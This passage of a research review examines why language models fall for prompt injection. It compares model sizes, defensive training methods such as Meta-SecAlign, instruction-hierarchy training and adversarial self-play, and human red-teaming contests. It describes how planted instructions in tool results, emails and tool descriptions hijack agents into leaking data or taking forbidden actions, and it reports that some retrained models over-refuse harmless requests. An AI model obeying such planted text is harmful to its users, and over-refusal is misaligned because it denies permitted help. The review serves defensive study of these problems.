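Another way is to make the attacker's task as easy as the user's. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose the most relevant document for a search. They recorded each model's choice, then planted an instruction in a document it had not chosen and ran the search again. The attack succeeded if the model put that document first. Obeying the instruction takes no more skill than choosing the most relevant document, and Yin and colleagues counted only runs with a valid answer.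 Larger models were still generally more vulnerable across the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

However, rankers are not agents, and a ranker has to let a document's content influence its output. Model design also mattered. Yin and colleagues found strong resistance in Flan-T5, an older kind of model that processes its input in a separate component before it generates output.

### Different attacks on the same models

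Larger size can both help and hurt a model's resistance to attack in the same experiment. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a smaller and a larger tuned model from each of three families, using agents whose tools returned malicious text. The three kinds of attack aimed to extract the user's data, replace the user's task, or change the agent's answer.

| Family and sizes | Extract data | Replace task | Change answer |
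|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 93.7% to 77.8% | 40.5% to 16.0% | 28.3% to 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 98.8% to 89.7% | 37.0% to 31.5% | 9.7% to 16.2% |
| InternLM2.5, 7B to 20B | 85.2% to 82.3% | 51.2% to 26.7% | 7.2% to 9.5% |

In all three families, the larger model resisted the first two attacks better and the third worse. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models resist overt attacks because they are better aligned with human values, but are more likely to accept text that resembles a normal request from the user because they follow instructions better. This fits the idea that refusal training protects mainly against requests that look harmful. That idea doesn't fully explain the results, because an attack can replace a task without asking for anything harmful. Xiong and colleagues also measured whether the agents still completed their users' tasks, but did not separate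 attacks that an agent rejected from those it tried and failed to carry out.

*MCP-ITP* (2026) studied tool poisoning, in which the attacker plants instructions in the description of a tool that the agent can use. Attacks succeeded more often on Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and more often still on OpenAI's o1-mini. This was mainly because stronger models ignored fewer of the attacks, not because they were better at finishing the attacker's task, although a model may ignore an instruction either because it missed it or because it rejected it. An earlier benchmark, *MCPTox* (2025), also found o1-mini especially vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 72.8% against an average of 36.5%, but it compared models from different developers and so can't isolate the effect of size.

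Larger Qwen3 models are much better at recognizing injections when asked to look for them. In *PromptArmor* (2025), which used language models as detectors, the 8-billion-parameter model missed about 27% of injections when it answered without reasoning first, while the 32-billion-parameter model missed almost none. Yet the 32-billion model was the easiest Qwen3 model to hijack when it acted as an agent in Xu and colleagues' test. The two tests differed, but the contrast suggests that these agents often fail to use their ability to recognize injections.

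### Errors in the test itself

Faulty test software can also make a small model look far more vulnerable than it is. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a test in which 62.8% of attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had appeared to succeed. The test had replaced 38 of its intended attacks with one crude attack, and had counted the agent's legitimate use of email and a database as signs of a takeover. After the researchers corrected these faults, none of the 43 attacks succeeded. The agent read the planted text in 41 of them and completed the user's task 72% of the time, so the attacks did not fail because the agent was incompetent. The researchers caution that it might still fall for cruder attacks, or for ones optimized against it.

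That model appears in several of these experiments. Its attack success rate was 0% here, 3.6% in Xu and colleagues' test, 27.1% in Yu and colleagues', and between 9.7% and 98.8% in Xiong and colleagues', depending on the attack. By comparison, moving from the 8-billion-parameter to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 changed Xiong and colleagues' results by 5 to 10 percentage points.

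## Experiments that change training or thinking time

Comparing models of different sizes can't fully separate the effect of a model's ability from the effect of its training. A cleaner experiment tests the same model before and after training it to resist injections. *Meta-SecAlign* did this with several models of different strength, so its results are evidence about both effects.

### How Meta-SecAlign trains a model

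The method starts by giving untrusted text a fixed place. The developer's software puts web pages, emails and tool results into a message type of their own, and text inside that message can't break out of it. Training then teaches the model to ignore instructions it finds there:

1. Take an ordinary exercise that has an instruction and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish.
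2. Plant an instruction from an unrelated exercise, such as a question about the origins of yoga, at the start or end of the data. In a tenth of the exercises, the planted text instead imitates a finished exchange followed by a new request.
3. Have the original model write two answers. It writes the preferred answer, a recipe, without seeing the planted question. It writes the rejected answer, about yoga, from the planted question alone.
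4. Show the model the exercise with the planted question, and adjust it to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

The last step uses a standard method, direct preference optimization. For each answer *a*, it measures how far training has raised that answer's probability:

$$g(a)=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(a)}.$$

Here *p*<sub>new</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer after reading the exercise with the planted question, and *p*<sub>old</sub> is the probability that a frozen copy of the original gives to it. Training then minimizes the loss

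$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(\text{recipe})-g(\text{yoga})\,]\big).$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the original. The loss falls as training makes the recipe more likely, relative to the yoga answer, than it was under the original model.

The planted questions are harmless, so a model can't do well in this training by refusing harmful content and has to rely on where the text appears. None of the 19,157 exercises is an agent task, so tests on agents are a fair check of whether the effect of the training carries over to them.

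An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, always planted the instruction at the end of the data. Models trained that way learned the shortcut of ignoring whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request. In one comparison, *Meta-SecAlign* trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with the planted text always at the end and tested it on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office work, travel and banking. Attacks never succeeded, but the agent completed only 15.5% of its users' tasks, sometimes because it produced no output at all. Varying the position of the planted text during training raised task completion to 84.5%, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time.

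Attacks also succeeded more often when GPT-5, rather than the Llama model being trained, wrote the training answers. On InjecAgent, a test in which a tool's output contains an instruction to make a malicious call, the attack success rate was 28.5% with GPT-5's answers and 0.5% with the model's own. GPT-5 is much stronger than Llama, but its answers differ in style, and the paper suggests that training on them shifts the model's style and weakens its security.

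The table compares the original Llama 3.3 with the models produced by both versions of the training. SEP is the test by Zverev and colleagues that hides a question in a longer text. Here an attack on SEP counts as successful if any of six ways of planting the question works.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: user tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
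| AgentDojo: attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent: attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| WASP: user tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP: attacker's goal achieved | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| SEP: attack success | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |

SecAlign blocked every attack on AgentDojo but left the agent nearly useless. Meta-SecAlign blocked almost as many attacks, and its agent completed far more tasks than the original model. In the logs, the original often failed to issue a usable tool call or got stuck in a loop. The training removed both faults, though the researchers could not determine why. The large rise was specific to this model; task completion fell by one or two percentage points for two Qwen models and Llama 4 Scout.

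*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger loss of usefulness in a smaller model, the released 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, it completed 29.9% of users' tasks, against 40.2% for the original Llama 3.1. It still resisted attacks well. Five fixed kinds of attack succeeded 0.8% of the time on average, down from 13.5%.

### Capability before and after training

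To compare capability, the paper used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, listed here from worst to best at following instructions. Before the training, Llama 3.3 was the easiest to attack on every benchmark. The training lowered attack success rates for all three models.

The difference between the two larger models probably comes from the later stages of training, when Meta taught Llama 3.3 to follow instructions better. This fits the argument that better instruction following makes models more vulnerable to injection. But Meta may have changed other things in those stages, such as safety training. The researchers wanted to train several sizes of model with one complete recipe but could not afford to, so they assumed that models in the same series had similar recipes. They don't know Llama 3.3's recipe.

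The weakest and strongest of the three also faced an attack that uses a model's internal workings to search for text that will make it obey. Before the training, this attack succeeded on 87.0% of 208 examples with the 8-billion-parameter model and 98.1% with Llama 3.3. Afterward it succeeded on 20.7% and 47.1%, so it still worked more than twice as often on the stronger model. This differs from the results of Howe and colleagues, which suggested that a larger model should end up more resistant when both learn from the same attacks, although the two models here trained with somewhat different settings.

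The same recipe also narrowed the gap between two Qwen models. Before training, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 3.4% of the time against Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and 26.7% of the time against the newer Qwen3.6 with 27 billion. The larger model completed about twice as many user tasks, so competence explains only part of that eightfold difference. After training, the rates were 0.7% for the smaller model and 2.2% for the larger. A few hours of training lowered the larger model's rate by 24.5 percentage points, slightly more than the original 23.3-point gap between the two models.

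Users of Meta-SecAlign can also strengthen or weaken the defense without retraining, by mixing the original and retrained models' parameters in different proportions. As the retrained model's share grew, the average attack success rate fell steadily while average performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so two models with nearly the same capability can differ greatly in resistance.

### Training on an instruction hierarchy

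Meta-SecAlign trains a model only to distinguish instructions from data. Training on an instruction hierarchy also requires the model to judge whether two instructions conflict.

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow compatible instructions and ignore conflicting ones. For the compatible ones, they split requests such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into pieces, placed the pieces at different priority levels, and trained the model to answer as though it had received the whole request at once. Defense against attempts to extract the developer's instructions improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. The retrained model also sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests (over-refusal).

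Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, gave the hierarchy an exact definition. Start with the set of all possible responses, $B_0$, and go through the sources in order of rank: system (the company that provides the model), developer, user and tool. Let $C_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of source *i*. Then

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both},\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

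Two instructions conflict when no response can satisfy both, whether or not either is harmful. The model should therefore ignore a user's request for a PIN that the system message forbids revealing. It should comply if the user asks for an answer in Spanish, because that conflicts with nothing.

The training tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between instructions. Each has a high-ranked rule, such as including a certain word or writing only valid code in a given format, and a blank space for a lower-ranked message. A short program checks whether the response obeys the rule. Another language model, with its safety guardrails removed, writes a message meant to make the model being trained break the rule. It tests the message on that model and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message several times,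 and reinforcement learning makes the answers that pass the check more likely. Because the attacker works against the current version of the model, the attacks get harder as the model improves.

Guo and colleagues retrained GPT-5-Mini this way. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, the share of responses that kept to the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so failures fell from about one in six to one in seventeen. The effect on quality was mixed:

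| | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests handled correctly, own tasks | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly, TensorTrust | 91% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83% | 83% |
| Chat responses preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| Score for user preferences about style | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The first row reflects training on similar tasks, in which the program counted a refusal as a failure. The second row comes from an outside game about guarding a password and suggests that the training neither fixed nor worsened over-refusal. Chat quality fell a little.

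To measure how much resistance a model can gain just by refusing, Guo and colleagues also repeated the training without the tasks that punish unnecessary refusals. The resulting model looks better if judged only on resistance, where the average score rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But correct handling of harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

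The training also improved resistance to prompt injection in agents, although none of the tasks that Guo and colleagues built asked a model to act as an agent. The share of attacks resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of attacks on agents, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. Paid human attackers who could keep revising their messages beat GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained model on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained model.

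### Training against an attacker that also learns

In IH-Challenge, the attacking model did not learn from one task to the next. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained the attacker as well. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, is an internal OpenAI model that started as a copy of GPT-5.5. It trained through self-play, practicing attacks on other models while they practiced resisting it.

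In each round, the training system picks a task, a defending model, and one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email or a single search result. GPT-Red gets a goal, such as making the agent leak private data. It can try drafts on the defender, read what happened and revise. It earns a reward only if the final version reaches the goal within the rules, and earns nothing if it tampers with something an outsider could not control. The defender earns its full reward only if it resists the attack and completes the user's task, so shutting down is not enough.

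The rewards push both sides to keep changing, because once a defender learns to resist one technique, GPT-Red has to find another. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. After one run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

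A controlled experiment with a smaller GPT-5 model also tested whether the attacker's learning affected the defender. It compared self-play, in which the attacker also learns, with training against two fixed attackers, one of which could try out its attacks first. The model trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up most resistant to unfamiliar direct injections. Because only the attacker differed, this is better evidence for the method than any comparison between commercial releases.

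OpenAI's public announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with people on a copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for people. Part of this gap comes from the conditions, because GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without trying it on the target, and much better once it could test and revise. The human figure also appears to describe typical attacks rather than the best from hundreds of contestants. In the original contest, people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, even though attacks on it succeeded less often per attempt than attacks on any other model. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may think of scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

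OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and then tested it on material it had not seen:

- On the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, which the researchers had kept out of training, and on unfamiliar datasets and coding tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%.
- When GPT-Red attacked it afresh in the copied contest, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.
- On the human-written attacks from that contest, none succeeded once the researchers had corrected one grading error.
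- On direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, it resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

The announcement reports a far lower failure rate, 0.05%, for one version of GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's direct injections. Failure rates for the same generation of model therefore range from almost zero to nearly half, depending on the attacks used, although some errors in the harder tests come from faulty grading. The human-written attacks are the most independent of these tests because GPT-Red had no part in them, but they are a fixed set that nobody adapted to GPT-5.6.

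OpenAI also reports that ordinary abilities and the handling of harmless requests did not get worse, and concludes that the gains come from resisting malicious instructions rather than refusing by default. GPT-5.6 was also more capable than its predecessors, so its better scores can't all be attributed to GPT-Red. OpenAI had trained several earlier releases with weaker versions of the attacker, so the steady improvement across its releases is little evidence of the effect of capability alone.

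### When more attacks gave a weaker defense

In November 2026, He and colleagues reported a case where training on a larger collection of successful attacks did not produce a more resistant model. They ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on.

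They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, using two training methods. These were supervised training, in which the model copies correct actions, and reinforcement learning, in which it chooses its own actions and is rewarded for good outcomes. Each figure below is the success rate of whichever unseen attack worked best. The last column gives results for a third generator, PIPETTE-Red, which He and colleagues designed.

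| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith supplied more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, but training on them gave the weaker defense in three of the four cases. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the study, points out that the largest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40. The other gaps were one or two tasks, so they could easily be chance. These gaps are also between models trained on the larger collection and models trained on the smaller one. Both collections may well have helped, because the researchers picked the 40 tasks on which simple attacks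 already worked against the untrained Qwen model.

He and colleagues think the likely cause is repetition. Once a generator finds a trick that works, it can earn its reward by reusing it on many tasks. Both generators have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their generator could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of these attacks may learn to resist only a few techniques.

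PIPETTE-Red rewards new techniques directly. It keeps a running catalog of techniques and gives each new attack an extra reward of

$$r=s\,(1-e),$$

where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *e* runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the catalog already explains it. A reworded copy of an old attack earns almost nothing extra. This generator produced the largest collection for both models, with 8,299 attacks for Qwen3, and the best defense in all four cases. More attacks are therefore not harmful in themselves. The experiment doesn't prove that variety made the difference, because the collections also differed in size and sampling, and another language model judged how new each technique was. But OpenAI's trouble with a single defender points the same way.

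The experiment also shows how training can lower attack success by making an agent worse at its job. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama's completion of ordinary tasks from 40.2% to 15.5%. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but it gave the model the same reward, zero, for obeying the attacker and for stopping work, even though these mistakes need opposite corrections. PIPETTE's own training method adds feedback on individual words and actions. With it, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, and fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.4% of the time on average.

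### Letting a model think longer

Thinking time offers a good test of the optimistic argument, since extra reasoning improves performance on many tasks while the model's training stays fixed.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the thinking time of two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage controlled by an attacker, who wanted it to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page that also contained instructions to output a particular word. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks, and the extra reasoning was the same kind developers use to improve ordinary performance.

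In many of these tests, attack success fell toward zero as thinking time grew. In some, it rose first because the model needed a certain amount of reasoning to do what the attacker wanted. In those tests, a single model showed the pattern of first becoming more able to carry out the attack and then more resistant to it.

Extra thinking did not reliably help with requests for harmful information. The rules there are ambiguous, and attackers could often word a request so that answering it did not clearly break them. Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a safe response: the model can separate the parts of its input, a rule exists, the model has access to the rule, and it applies the rule to the case. Thinking longer helps only with the last. In the arithmetic tests, the prompt met the other three by marking the attacker's passage and telling the model to ignore it. An agent reading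 email seldom has such a clear rule. Reasoning also gives attackers a new target, and the researchers found an attack that works by getting the model to think less.

Later results are less consistent. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* found a similar benefit for open models under injection, but *When Coding Agents Get Arms* found that overall attack success on GPT-6 Astra rose with reasoning effort. *Meta-SecAlign* includes a comparison of GPT-5 at three settings:

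| GPT-5 | No reasoning | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond score | 68.6% | 67.3% | 85.1% |
| SEP: attack success | 52.8% | 64.5% | 52.6% |
| AlpacaFarm: attack success | 1.0% | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo: attack success | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| WASP: agent started on attacker's goal | 44.1% | 0% | 0% |
| WASP: attacker's goal achieved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

High reasoning raised the science score by more than 16 points but did not change attack success on SEP. On SEP and AlpacaFarm, where the planted instruction asks for a fixed word, attacks succeeded more often with a little reasoning than with none. Reasoning helped most clearly in web browsing, where GPT-5 stopped taking first steps toward the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, attacks almost never worked at any setting, so reasoning had little room to help.

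The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. PIPETTE trains a model to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the planned action serves something the user asked for. In a test on Qwen3, adding these checks to reinforcement learning lowered attack success from 3.6% to 2.4% and raised the share of users' tasks completed under attack from 45.5% to 56.9%. The model trained without the checks already resisted most attacks, so the added reasoning mainly helped the agent continue the user's task.

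### Recognizing authority, refusing, or remembering attacks

A lower attack success rate could mean that a model has learned whose instructions to follow, that it refuses more often, or that it recognizes attacks like those in its training. Testing with harmless planted instructions helps separate these explanations, because their content gives the model no reason to refuse. With GPT-5 at high reasoning, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo but 52.6% of the time on SEP, where the hidden instructions are usually harmless. The rates were 2.3% and 74.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 1.9% and 4.0% for the retrained Llama 3.3, a much weaker model.

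This contrast suggests that the commercial models' resistance depends heavily on whether an attack looks like one. The comparison is loose, because commercial services may include hidden filters, and OpenAI and Google may not have trained their models to ignore every harmless question in a document. But if a model follows half of the innocent instructions it gets from sources with no authority, its good scores elsewhere can't come only from checking whether a source has authority.

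*Meta-SecAlign* also tested whether its training had simply taught the model to avoid text that looks like an instruction. The researchers gave both the original Llama 3.3 and the retrained model 804 commands as data and asked them to rewrite each one more clearly. The original rewrote 19.8% correctly, and the retrained model 78.9%. In another test, they scattered several versions of one planted instruction through the middle of news articles, a position that never occurred in training. The original obeyed in 52.9% of cases and the retrained model in none. These results suggest that the model had not just learned to refuse or memorized where injections appear.

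That lesson depends on the developer's software putting untrusted text in the right slot, and it doesn't follow from hierarchy training in general. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-20b on an instruction hierarchy, but when He and colleagues tested it with five fixed kinds of attack, an average of 47.3% of the attacks succeeded, the highest rate among the four untreated models they tested. Training with PIPETTE cut the rate to 2.2% and left the model's performance on ordinary tasks about the same.

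Familiarity with particular attacks still accounts for some of the gains. The search attack that succeeded on 47.1% of examples against the retrained Llama 3.3 asked for the same harmless word as the fixed attacks, which succeeded on 0.5%. Both kinds of attack came from sources with equal authority, so a model that judged only by the source should have resisted them equally well. Guo and colleagues saw something similar when they froze their retrained GPT-5-Mini and trained a new attacker against it. Few attacks worked at first, but the success rate rose steadily as the attacker learned. The rise was much slower when a second copy of the model checked each response for violations of the hierarchy.

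## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the model

Testing the frozen GPT-5-Mini with only the early attacks would not have revealed that model's weakness. Fixed attacks can also make very different models look similarly safe. *IterInject* (2026) tested four models on the same 248 cases, using a program that starts from prepared injections and revises them after each failure. The prepared injections worked in one to eight cases per model. With revision, attacks succeeded in 86 cases (35%) against GLM-5.1, 150 (60%) against MiniMax-M2.7, 162 (65%) against the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and 237 (96%) against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

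Two public contests ran this kind of test on more models, with people as the adaptive attackers.

### The Agent Red Teaming contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a red-teaming contest, in which people attack systems to find their weaknesses. The security company Gray Swan ran it from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. One agent acted as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to get it to reveal another patient's records. Participants saw the agent's responses immediately and could revise their attacks, but they didn't know which model they were attacking.

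Attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these, or 3.4%, got an agent to break its rules. The published success rates are higher, at 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect attacks, because the organizers divided successes by user sessions, which evidently contained several attempts each.

| Result the attacker wanted | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
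| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopt a conflicting objective | 7.0% | – |

Indirect attacks did best when the attacker wanted an action and worst when the attacker wanted forbidden content. We would expect this if refusal training mainly protects against content that looks harmful. The comparison isn't controlled, though. The organizers labeled scenarios as direct or indirect, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

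Every model eventually failed in every scenario, so the attack success rate per scenario can't be used to rank them. Measured by the success rate per session, Claude models were the most resistant. OpenAI's o3 may look less resistant than it was because it joined late, after participants had practiced for weeks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also compares resistance with scores on GPQA, the set of science questions. More capable models tended to resist somewhat better, but there were many exceptions. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar scores but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on capability benchmarks, but its resistance did not improve to match. Newer models were not much more resistant than older ones. The researchers concluded that size, capability and thinking time had only a limited relationship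 with resistance.

This comparison used attacks that participants had developed against other models, so it does not measure how well each model would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The later contest, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, covered only indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The contest had 41 scenarios, including four in a pilot round that the results exclude. The agent used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in eight.

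Each scenario began partway through a job, just as the agent was about to read something the attacker controlled. The attacker could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. They wrote the planted text, and the agent then had one turn to respond, in which it could use several tools. Attackers could adapt between attempts, but they couldn't respond to the agent within a conversation or build up an attack over several messages.

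Real attackers usually know much less about an agent's work than the attackers in this test. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their attack success rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The rates are not an upper bound for attacks spread over several turns.

Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents using tools, 3.13% on agents operating a computer and 2.51% on coding agents. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real coding sessions, which the researchers suggest may have resembled the models' safety training more closely. Some models were instead most vulnerable when operating a computer. Attacks in that setting succeeded 16.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly double its rate with tools, and 1.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.6% with tools.

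Participants could choose which scenarios and anonymous models to attack, so effort was uneven. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. But most models faced 130 to 160 people, and those that faced more did not have clearly higher attack success rates. Successes mostly grew in proportion to attempts, but sometimes rose suddenly when somebody found a template that worked widely. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A model's attack success rate therefore depends partly on whether anyone happened to find such a template and use it on that model.

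The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the contest, one in late 2025 and five between early 2026 and August.

### What 13 models can tell us about capability

Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 models and found a correlation of −0.31 (on a scale from −1 to 1) between the success rate of attacks on a model and the model's score on GPQA Diamond. Models with higher scores therefore tended to resist attacks better. The *p*-value was 0.3, which means that if capability and resistance were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance in about 30% of samples of this size.

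A result like this can easily be misread as evidence that capability makes no difference. A confidence interval shows how much it leaves open. The usual method transforms the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is approximately normal:

$$z=\operatorname{artanh}(r)=\operatorname{artanh}(-0.31)\approx-0.32,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{13-3}}\approx0.32.$$

Extending 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range for *z* of −0.94 to 0.30, which converts back to a 95% interval for the correlation of about −0.74 to 0.29.

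At the lower end of the interval, a correlation of −0.74, more capable models would be much harder to attack, and differences in capability would account for about 55% of the variation in attack success. At the upper end, more capable models would be slightly easier to attack. The contest results are compatible with both. With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant. The interval is also probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent, although they included three Claude models, two from OpenAI's GPT-5 series and two of Amazon's Nova models.

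The contest shows that models with similar scores can differ in resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Both had thinking switched on, which makes them easier to compare than most pairs. However, Kimi can't process images, so it wasn't tested on the computer scenarios in which Gemini did worst. In tool use, where both models were tested, attacks on Gemini succeeded 8.9% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes that more capable models were not always more resistant.

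Within the Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against more capable models: 1.3% of the time against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. This is the contest's best evidence that capability helps, but the three models may not have had the same training against attacks, and only Haiku had thinking switched on.

The comparison also depends on the concealment rule, which usually required the agent to give no sign of the harmful action. When the Claude models carried out the action, Haiku's replies met this requirement 41.9% of the time, Sonnet's 37.1% and Opus's 23.7%. Dividing the success rates by these shares suggests that the models carried out the harmful action in about 3.1%, 2.7% and 2.1% of attempts, respectively. These estimates are rough because nine scenarios used only one of the two checks and participants chose which attempts to submit for judging. By this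 measure, Haiku was about 1.5 times as vulnerable as Opus, compared with more than 2.5 times by success rate. Opus's advantage may have come more from what it told the user afterward than from resisting the instruction.

The contests provide little evidence about how thinking time affects resistance. Most models in the Arena had thinking turned off, so its ranking may not hold for agents that reason before acting. The organizers tested Kimi K2 both ways on attacks saved from the contest, which succeeded 35% of the time without thinking and 30% with it. In the 2025 contest, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant, but longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

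### Why attacks on strong models also work on weak ones

After the Arena closed, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran each one on every model that could handle it. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant models often worked on the others too. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models. The 2025 contest had found the same pattern with different models. Models that are more resistant to attack are not necessarily more capable.

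The researchers suggest that an attack can get past thorough safety training only by exploiting something basic about how models follow instructions. Other models share that weakness, so the attack works on them too. Attacks on vulnerable models can rely on simpler tricks that a well-trained model has learned to resist.

Much of the asymmetry would appear even without this difference. Suppose people try the same 1,000 attacks on two models. In this invented example, 200 beat the weak model, 10 beat the strong one, and eight beat both. Of the attacks that beat the strong model, 80% also beat the weak one, but only 4% of those that beat the weak model also beat the strong one. The eight shared attacks are a large share of a small group and a small share of a large group. In general,

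$$\frac{P(\text{beats weak}\mid\text{beats strong})}{P(\text{beats strong}\mid\text{beats weak})}=\frac{P(\text{beats weak})}{P(\text{beats strong})}.$$

The equation is exact only when both models face the same attacks, and in the Arena people wrote attacks for each model separately. Still, it leads us to expect some asymmetry whenever one model is more resistant than another, so asymmetry alone doesn't show that the two models fail for different reasons.

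The high success rate on other models of attacks that beat Opus is more informative, because it shows that the models share weaknesses. If their weaknesses were unrelated, an attack that beat Opus would do no better on another model than an average attack, and average attacks succeeded on at most 8.5% of attempts. The exact rates are less certain, because 44 attacks is a small sample and participants may have developed some of them on easier models first. Each attack also ran only once per model, and many did not work a second time even on the model they had originally beaten.

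Attackers can therefore reuse attacks developed against a resistant model on other models, including cheaper ones that companies may choose for routine work. The source of a test set also matters to researchers. The saved attacks included 344 that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had beaten Opus, so a model could resist most of them without being able to resist the best attacks.

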